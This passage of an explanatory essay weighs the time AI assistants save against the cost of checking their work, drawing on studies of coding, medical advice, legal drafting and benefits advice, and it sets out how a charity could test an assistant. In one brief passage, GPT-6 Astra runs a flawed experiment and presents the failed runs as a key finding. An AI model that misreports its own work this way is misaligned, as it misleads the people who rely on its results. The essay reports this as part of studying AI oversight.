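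Employers who want people to keep checking have a related problem, because a bonus for each error caught has to grow as errors become rarer. A lawyer who spends five minutes on each check catches an invented case about once in 20 checks when the error rate is 5%, and once in 40 when it is 2.5%. The bonus would have to double, from about 100 minutes' pay to about 200, to cover the lawyer's time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The problem is smaller when an AI fails in predictable places, because people can concentrate their checks there.

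### Where fluency enters

Fluency increases B because a person can make a loosely worded request and get back text that needs little rewriting. But fluency can lower d if good prose makes errors harder to notice, and it can also lower the share of answers that people check.

Suppose a more natural assistant saves an extra five minutes per task but makes people ten percentage points less likely to catch an error when they check. The net time saved then rises by 4.75 minutes for the letter and falls by 4.9 minutes for the citation. A drop of less than six percentage points in the share of citations people check would also cancel the extra five minutes.

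Those ten points are a guess, because the experiments on conversational and assertive style haven't measured how fluency alone affects d. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), where "fluency" means skill at using AI, offers indirect evidence from 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions, but the share of conversations in which they checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower. Anthropic suggests that this may be because polished work looks finished, because accuracy matters less for some of these tasks, or because people test the results outside the chat.

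### Which answers are cheap to check?

A user who checks every answer gains time only if checking takes less time than the assistant saves. This is true however accurate the assistant is, so it helps to compare the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it without the assistant.

| Task | How to check | Checking compared with doing |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing the user's own text | Compare it with the original | Much quicker |
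| Writing code | Run tests | Much quicker once good tests exist |
| A long calculation | Use a calculator or put the answer back into the problem | Usually quicker, but not for a simple sum |
| Finding a source | Open it | Quick for whether it exists, slower for whether it supports the claim |
| Summarising an unread document | Read the document | About the same |
| Advice in an unfamiliar field | Research it or ask an expert | About the same, or more |

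*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) also lists code, mathematics and web links among the tasks where checking is easier than solving. Some preparation can move a task into this group. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of naming a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous players makes an answer easier to check, though an obscure name would still take some work.

Tests can only catch the faults they are written to detect. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes measuring a "Verification Tax", the cost of tests, reviews and repairs divided by the cost of generating the code. A low ratio can mean that the code is easy to check or that someone skipped the tests.

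Long professional documents are slow to check. *HAIF* (2026) observes that an AI can write a 20-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours. OpenAI researchers estimated the review time for 220 tasks from a range of professions in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The researchers assumed that an expert would redo the whole task unless the model's work was better than a human expert's.

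GPT-5's work was better 39% of the time, so using it saved about 44 minutes per task. GPT-4o's was better only 12.5% of the time, and using it added an hour. The break-even rate was about 28%. Newer models have replaced both, but better drafts alone can't eliminate the time spent on review. Lijo calculates that even if every GPT-5 draft had been acceptable, review would have limited the experts to working about 3.6 times as fast.

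The estimate may understate the benefits, because experts can often repair a draft instead of starting again. But it may also overstate them, because it assumes that reviewers catch every unacceptable draft and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

Whether people check an AI's answer seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations of the AI's answer reduced overreliance for harder mazes but not for easy ones, since checking the explanation of an easy maze took about as much effort as solving it. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. Making answers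 easier to check may therefore reduce overreliance more than telling people to be careful.

When checking the whole answer takes too much effort, a user can check only the few claims that would do the most damage if wrong, or use the answer unchecked if the expected harm from an error (pC) is less than the benefit (B). Unchecked use might be reasonable for a summary of a long article read out of curiosity, but not for a summary of a contract the user is about to sign.

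### Costs the formula leaves out

C can include everyone's losses, but the person who decides whether to check may count only their own. Suppose an invented case leads to 2,000 lost minutes, and a lawyer expects to bear only 100 of them. The lawyer gains 15 minutes by leaving the citation unchecked and about 14 by checking it, so skipping the check looks sensible, even though it loses 80 minutes when everyone's losses are included.

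*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that this kind of mismatch between workers and their institutions can lower the quality of work even when nobody misjudges the AI. Its model also predicts that a small difference in people's ability to spot errors can decide whether they check at all. In the courts, some of the burden falls on judges. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that 712 decisions worldwide had dealt with AI-invented material by the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year.

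The formula treats each use separately, so it doesn't account for errors repeated across many users. An accountant who misremembers a tax deadline misleads only their own clients, but a popular assistant could give the same wrong date to thousands of people. If two of them compared answers, their agreement would seem to confirm the mistake. However, a developer who finds such an error may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

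*HAIF* warns that experienced staff may catch AI errors well at first but get worse over months without practice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study of first-year medical students who used AI drafts to revise their clinical notes. Two-thirds found the AI notes helpful as a first draft, but 21% said the tool might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note. If people lose skill, d falls. They also take longer to do the task alone, which raises B, so the assistant can appear more useful partly because its users have got worse at the work.

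## What happens when people use assistants for real tasks?

Researchers measure what an assistant adds by comparing people who have one with people who don't. Early studies include Noy and Zhang's (2023) experiment on professional writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) study of customer support. Less experienced people gained the most in both kinds of work, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

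Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment with recruiters, also led a field experiment with consultants. Using an assistant helped the consultants on tasks that suited the model, but they did worse with it on a task chosen to mislead the model. The researchers called the limit of the model's abilities a "jagged frontier" because it doesn't match what looks easy or hard to a person.

Developers have long since replaced the models in all three studies. The best recent evidence comes from software, where companies keep a record of every change to their code.

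### Software: more code, less review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Most used Cursor or Claude Code, which take requests in plain language like a chat assistant but can also edit files.

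The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated gain from AI is 25% rather than 50%.

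By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by about 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. Some of that shared increase may also have been due to AI, for instance because everyone had better models, but the researchers can't tell how much. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

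The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the benefit was uneven. Output rose by 44% after a developer adopted AI in codebases started since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, where the rise could be due to chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although productive developers may just use AI more.

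The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and it used automated review to cover most of the gap.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

With the growth in volume, roughly four times as many changes went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. Some of the time saved therefore came from checking less, which is a gain only if the unchecked code was sound.

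The evidence on code quality is reassuring but limited. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure would detect a fault nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or roughly $20 per pull request by the end. He and colleagues regard this company as close to a best case because it gave developers unlimited access to the tools and had a lot of new code, so other companies should probably expect smaller benefits.

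### From writing code to releasing software

A pull request is still only a step towards something people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones and tracked how their output changed. The effect on coding activity grew with each generation of tools:

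- 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types
- 140% once developers also had agents they could work with interactively
- 180% once they also had agents that work on their own

The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding activity led to just 50% more projects and 30% more software releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

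They attribute the drop to the parts of the job that people still do, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula that economists normally use for this, with AI and human effort given equal weight, output is

[½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3),

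where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human one, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with an unlimited amount of AI effort, it could rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

Releases may be too strict a measure, because one release can contain many improvements. Total app use is even less sensitive, since people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. But a company that bases its forecasts on how much faster its programmers write code will probably be disappointed.

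The same point helps explain why earlier studies of programmers disagreed. He and colleagues cite randomised trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and another study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. Isolated tasks leave out most of the review and coordination, and mature projects contain years of decisions that a newcomer, human or AI, doesn't know about. The results from He and colleagues for old and new code fit this pattern.

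Findings also differ on who benefits. In writing and customer support, less experienced workers gained most, but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports the opposite for programming. AI had raised coding productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and all of the gain came from experienced programmers. Beginners hardly benefited, though they used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27%). He et al., who studied newer tools, found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers.

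A plausible reason is that anyone who can read can tell whether a letter or customer reply is roughly right, while a beginner often can't tell whether a program is. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation. Newer tools test more of their own code, which may have narrowed the gap.

### Measured against an employee's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

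Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They point out that this doesn't mean the work was 65% finished. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it, so someone still has to find and fix the faults.

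When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure matched the data, so to catch the error, a reader would have had to ask why so many runs had failed.

Mollick, who worked with Dell'Acqua on the study of consultants, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the gaps in the best models' abilities are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. That may be true of the work he gives them, but simple errors have only become rarer. Claude Fable 5.2 still answered about 12% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrongly.

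Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to judge its own draft is a poor substitute for human review.

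These results are better evidence about replacing an employee than about helping one, because nobody worked alongside the models. An employee might well save time by starting from a draft that meets four-fifths of the requirements. The test also leaves out one of the models' successes, a basic chart-making task that Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

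### Health: good advice that didn't get through

A model can also score far higher than the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these problems at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

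Three groups each had a different assistant, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would, and they mostly used a search engine or relied on what they already knew. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were about 1.76 times as high in the group without an assistant, which implies a rate of somewhat under half.

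All the groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next. Around 43% of their choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Choosing the right next step matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what it's called. Even so, people without an assistant were also more likely to name the serious conditions that call for urgent action.

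Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the correct information had gone missing.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

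Some of the information never reached the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out details the model needed. Seven of those users added more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. A doctor would have known what to ask, but a patient may not realise that it matters whether a headache came on suddenly.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model picked out a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that instead. In the worst example, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

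For all three models, though, the larger loss came after the assistant had made the right suggestion. The assistants mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did little better than if they had picked from the assistant's suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

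Comparing models and people on naming conditions may be slightly unfair, since an answer needed only one relevant condition to count and longer lists are more likely to include one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem because everyone had to pick a single option. On that measure, the gap between the models alone and the people using them was about 12 points or more, compared with 60 for naming conditions.

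Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people using the same assistants. This result matches Laban and Hayashi's expectation that real conversations would go worse than simulated ones.

The three assistants date from 2024, and participants were paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone with a real headache would know more about it than a written description contains and would care more about the answer, but might also be too frightened to think clearly. Most of the cases involved common conditions, so an assistant might have helped more with rare conditions that people wouldn't think to search for.

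Better models should reduce some of these failures. Assistants now ask more questions, which would help when users leave out symptoms. An assistant could also give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, to spare users the choice, but they would then accept its mistakes more easily too. When Zheng and colleagues' assistant asked questions first, people accepted more of both its right and its wrong answers.

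### Do doctors do better with an assistant?

Bean and colleagues cite studies in which assistants helped doctors surprisingly little, even though doctors should benefit more than patients because they know which details matter and can recognise an implausible diagnosis. A 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found that a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. Another 2024 study found that physicians with a model did only marginally better on diagnosis problems than physicians without one, and that the model alone did better than both.

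Radiologists had a similar result in 2023 with an AI that reads chest X-rays. They were no more accurate with its help, even though the AI alone was more accurate than they were with or without it. The doctors didn't make full use of its advice, and the way it phrased its answers can't have been the problem, because it was not a conversational assistant.

This is nearly the reverse of the film and puzzle experiments, in which people followed wrong advice far too often. Experts may rely too little on an assistant because they have their own answer and reasons to defend it. The trials all used older systems, and doctors have had several years since then to get used to AI. But a newer model's high score on diagnosis problems wouldn't show that doctors do better when they use it.

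### Legal work, with the inventions counted

Most studies of assistants at work measure speed and quality, and both measures can miss invented facts. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial of legal work, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) also looked at invented material. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota did six tasks the researchers had developed with working lawyers, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

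Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in combinations assigned at random. OpenAI's o1-preview was a general-purpose model that reasoned before it answered. Vincent, made by the legal technology company vLex, combines a language model with a search of legal sources.

On five of the six tasks, the tools raised productivity by 50% to 130%. At the same quality, a 50% gain would cut an hour's work to 40 minutes, and a 130% gain would cut it to 26. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports that an earlier version of the study had a range of 34% to 140%.

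The students' work also got better, which was a new result. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), had found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

*Legal AI past the productivity question* (AI World, 2026) reports that work done with Vincent contained invented material at roughly the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new inventions. Minnesota Law says Vincent reduced the number of inventions, but the published abstract reports only that Vincent did not add more.

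A trial that measured only time and depth of analysis would have made o1-preview look safe. In practice, a lawyer would have to weigh those benefits against the time needed to find its fabrications and the harm done by any that reached a court. Vincent also sped up the work, but without adding to these problems, at least compared with students working alone.

The participants were students, so they did not risk losing a client or facing a judge over a mistake. Newer tools have since surpassed both of those tested, and many general assistants can now search for sources as Vincent did. The trial is therefore better evidence that looking up sources can remove most of the added risk than evidence of how often any current assistant invents a case.

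### Invented cases in court

The best-known record of such mistakes outside the laboratory is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It therefore omits inventions that nobody noticed or that a judge let pass without comment.

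Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They often do so because they can't get a lawyer. An assistant may help them more than it helps a lawyer, since they would otherwise work alone. But they are less likely to know where to look up a case or what a real citation should contain.

New cases have been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers don't seem to have stopped using AI. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

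The decline may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures imply about 940 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government counted only 712 decisions by the end of 2025. If both figures come from the same database, Charlotin found more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow as well. Courts also take time to rule, and a decision in September may concern a document from the spring, so an improvement in the models would take months to show up in the count.

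Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." A study of whole court systems gives some support to that view. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT.

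This shows that lawyers working without AI make mistakes too, but the 6% doesn't measure how often they cite cases that don't exist. Many defective citations contain a slip, such as a wrong page number, and a reader can still find the case. The three researchers say it is remarkably hard to tell invented citations apart from human error on this scale. A few hundred invented cases could easily go unnoticed among millions of filings and still harm the people in those lawsuits.

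They also distinguish between whether a cited authority is real and whether the citation describes it defensibly. Charlotin's entry on *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lists ten instances of invented case law and seven of misrepresented case law.

In that case, the lawyers' attempt to check made things worse. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the citations instead of correcting the record. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT for proof, when a court database would have settled the matter in minutes.

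### When do a person and a model beat the better of the two?

The trials of coding and legal work compared people who had AI with people who didn't. The medical studies also tested the model working alone, and it usually did better than people using it. People can do better with an assistant than without one and still do worse than the assistant alone.

Suppose a person would get 60 out of 100 questions right alone, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose also that the person follows 93% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, roughly the rates Shaw and Nave found for people who consulted a chatbot on trick puzzles. When the person rejects the model's answer, they use their own.

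| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| Model alone | 60 | 90 |
| Person with the model | 63 | 89 |

With the weaker model, there are 24 questions that only the person would get right and 24 that only the model would. The person corrects the model on about five of the first group and rejects its correct answer on about two of the second, so together they do better than either alone. With the stronger model, the first group shrinks to six questions and the second grows to 36. The person corrects the model on one and rejects its correct answer on between two and three. The person does far better than they would alone, but slightly worse than if they had copied every answer.

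A person can beat a very good model only by being right where the model is wrong and recognising when that has happened. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study fell well short of this, since they often left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned.

The model working alone isn't always an alternative, though. It did well on the medical cases because doctors had written out every relevant detail, and nobody does that for a patient at home. A lawyer remains responsible for a document no matter who drafted it. It makes more sense to compare the assistant with a web search for the patient and with an unaided draft for the lawyer.

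On that comparison, the clearest gains are in writing new code and in legal drafting with a tool that looks up its sources. Early studies also found gains in professional writing and customer support. In all of these tasks, people can usually check the result by reading it, looking it up or running it. The evidence doesn't show a gain for people trying to diagnose themselves, or a clear gain for developers changing old code. In both cases, the assistant needs details that the user may not know to mention, such as how suddenly a pain began or why someone wrote the code in an odd way.

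## What evaluation would show that an assistant is useful for a given task?

Suppose a charity that advises people on welfare benefits is considering an assistant for its 90 advisers. The supplier's evidence doesn't show whether the charity's clients would get better advice, because it consists of a high score on a standard test and a survey in which most users were satisfied.

### What scores and satisfaction leave out

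A benchmark score comes from giving a model the complete question and marking its answer. It doesn't reflect how a user might leave out a detail, misread the answer or spot a mistake in it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took maths, physics and moral reasoning questions from a standard benchmark and asked people to answer them with a chatbot's help. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average than a small Llama model. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if they had tried the question themselves first.

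A model's accuracy on a question was also a weak guide to how well people using the model did on it. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been at least 0.88 if involving a person had made no difference. Both models are old, but newer ones still depend on what users type and how they use the answer. General tests can also miss important changes, as they mostly missed the extra mistakes made by Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

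Satisfaction depends on things users can see, such as speed and tone. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes pilots of an assistant that answers questions using UK government guidance. In the app pilot, 64% of users were satisfied, though that figure appears to come from 45 survey responses and could easily be 14 points too high or too low. In a separate test, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. Speed is a real benefit, but it doesn't make an answer correct. An assistant that merely sounds more confident might also please more users, as assertive answers pleased Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

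People usually answer surveys before they know whether the advice was right. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, confidence labels and sources changed people's ratings of an answer at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

People can follow an assistant's advice without benefiting from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

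### The task and the comparator

The charity should start with a narrow task, such as answering advisers' questions about eligibility while they prepare a client's case. It also needs to decide who will use the assistant, because a new volunteer and a specialist with 20 years' experience may gain very different amounts. Finally, it needs to compare the assistant with what advisers do now, which is look in a manual, search the web or ask a supervisor.

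Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't shows whether it helps. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76%.

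The researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other outside help, so the 27-point gain is over answering from memory. A caseworker with a manual would probably get more than 49%. The charity's comparison group should keep its usual tools, or the trial will make the assistant look better than it is.

The charity also has to choose a main outcome. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a housing-advice chatbot and will judge it by whether fewer people become homeless or come close enough that councils owe them legal help. That is a demanding test because many other things affect whether someone loses their home. A more practical main outcome for the charity is whether clients received correct advice. It could also follow up a sample of them some months later to see what happened.

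### Questions and graders

The best source of test questions is a random sample of last year's enquiries with personal details removed. Real enquiries contain the spelling mistakes and missing facts that a person writing test questions tends to leave out. A random sample may still contain too few awkward cases, so the charity should add some:

- *Questions nobody could answer as asked.* "How much will she get?" has no answer if the adviser hasn't given the client's income. A good response asks for it.
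- *Questions with a mistaken premise.* "How does my client apply for tax credits?" assumes that the UK still has tax credits, which ended in April 2025. A good response points this out.
- *Pairs that differ in one detail.* In Gosciak and colleagues' test, an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a working-age client without a disability could not.

Advisers should ask these questions in their own words, without a list of possible answers. The trial grew out of a chatbot built by the company Nava. That chatbot got 85% of questions right when they were multiple-choice, but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended. The charity should also repeat some questions on different days, because Full Fact found that answers can change, and keep some of its questions secret so that the supplier can't tune the assistant to them.

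Specialists then grade each answer by the harm it could do.

| Grade | What could happen to the client |
|---|---|
| Minor error | A needless phone call or a slightly confusing letter |
| Moderate error | A delayed payment that the client eventually gets |
| Severe error | A missed appeal deadline, a large debt or the loss of a home |

Omissions, such as a missing deadline, count too. A plain accuracy score doesn't show these differences. In the GOV.UK pilots, for example, "inaccurate" answers often addressed only part of a question. Graders should also record needless refusals.

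Two specialists should grade each piece of advice without knowing whether an assistant was involved. Because the assistant's prose may reveal its involvement, someone can first copy all the advice into the same short template. The graders need to see both what the assistant wrote and what the client received, because an adviser may have fixed or added errors.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

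An average can hide the harm that wrong answers do. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions on which language models had produced wrong suggestions. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly with no suggestion, a wrong suggestion and a right suggestion. The last column is the accuracy above which a chatbot would do more good than harm, which is (no suggestion − wrong suggestion) ÷ (right suggestion − wrong suggestion).

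| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

A chatbot that was right 80% of the time would help a great deal with the hard questions and do slight harm on the easy ones. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them. Still, the charity might reasonably decide to offer the chatbot only for questions its advisers find difficult.

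The caseworkers' own opinions would not have revealed any of this, because their perception of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

To measure reliance more precisely, the charity can have advisers write down their own answer, then see the assistant's answer and decide whether to change theirs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed used this design. Suppose advisers work through 200 prepared cases this way, and the assistant is right on 160 of them.

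| Adviser's own answer | Assistant | Cases | Correct after seeing the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 112 | 112 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 28 | 21 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |

Advisers end up agreeing with 142 of the assistant's 160 right answers (89%), but this overstates their judgement because they already had the right answer in 112 of those cases. In the 48 cases where they were initially wrong and the assistant was right, they accepted the correction 30 times (63%), a rate researchers call *relative AI reliance*. In the 28 cases where they were initially right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 21 times (75%), which is their *relative self-reliance*. Both rates should be high. Overall, correct answers rise from 140 to 163.

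The 12 cases in the last row count towards neither measure, because the adviser and the assistant were both wrong from the start.

Writing an answer down first may change how people use the assistant. Advisers wouldn't normally do this, and in Chang and colleagues' experiment it narrowed the gap between the two models. The charity should therefore collect these first answers in a separate exercise and let advisers in the main trial work as they usually would. It should also use its own advisers, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review tested people without relevant expertise.

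### Three groups of advisers

For the main trial, the charity randomly assigns advisers to one of three groups: no assistant, the assistant, or the assistant with a checking step. The check might require advisers to open the official rule before giving advice, or to send every draft to a supervisor. Including the third group lets the charity judge whether the check is worth the time it takes.

SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes Caddy, an assistant that Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester built around such a check, with supervisors reviewing every draft. A UK government case study, *Caddy*, gives early results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of drafts unchanged, and a checked answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. The results are promising,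 but supervisors can approve a wrong draft, and Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident even when half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Grading the final advice independently would show how much of the improvement was real.

The number of cases the charity needs depends on the size of the improvement it wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct advice in two groups, the number of cases per group is about

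n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 70% to 80%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 cases per group.

The figure of 290 cases per group is correct only if every case is independent, but one adviser's results tend to be alike because a good adviser gets most cases right. The charity therefore has to multiply 290 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per adviser and ρ measures how alike each adviser's results are. With 20 cases per adviser and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 566 cases, or 29 advisers. Three groups need 87 of the charity's 90 advisers. A smaller charity would have to join with others, or have each adviser work under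 all three arrangements in random order.

Smaller differences take far more cases to detect. To detect a rise from 80% to 85% when the check is added, the charity would need about 900 cases per group, and more if some cases are similar. It probably can't run that many, so the 200 prepared cases may be a better way to see whether the check catches wrong answers.

For every real case, the charity records whether the final advice was correct, any harm that followed, and the total staff time, including the supervisor's time and any time spent fixing problems later. Gosciak and colleagues found almost no difference in speed (a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without), but their suggestions appeared automatically, so nobody spent time writing a request.

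The results should cover every adviser in the group, including those who ignore the assistant. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, and use declined over time. Keen users may be better or worse than their colleagues to begin with, so counting only them would bias the randomized comparison.

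### A pass mark in advance

Before anyone sees the results, the charity should write down what would count as success. For example:

1. The share of correct advice must rise, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise must lie above zero.
2. Total staff time per case must not increase by more than two minutes.
3. The assistant must make no severe errors in 3,000 test questions.

If the assistant passes only with the checking step, the charity adopts it only with the checking step.

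Without a rule like this, the charity could easily find a success by chance. If an assistant had no effect and the charity looked at ten unrelated outcomes, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant.

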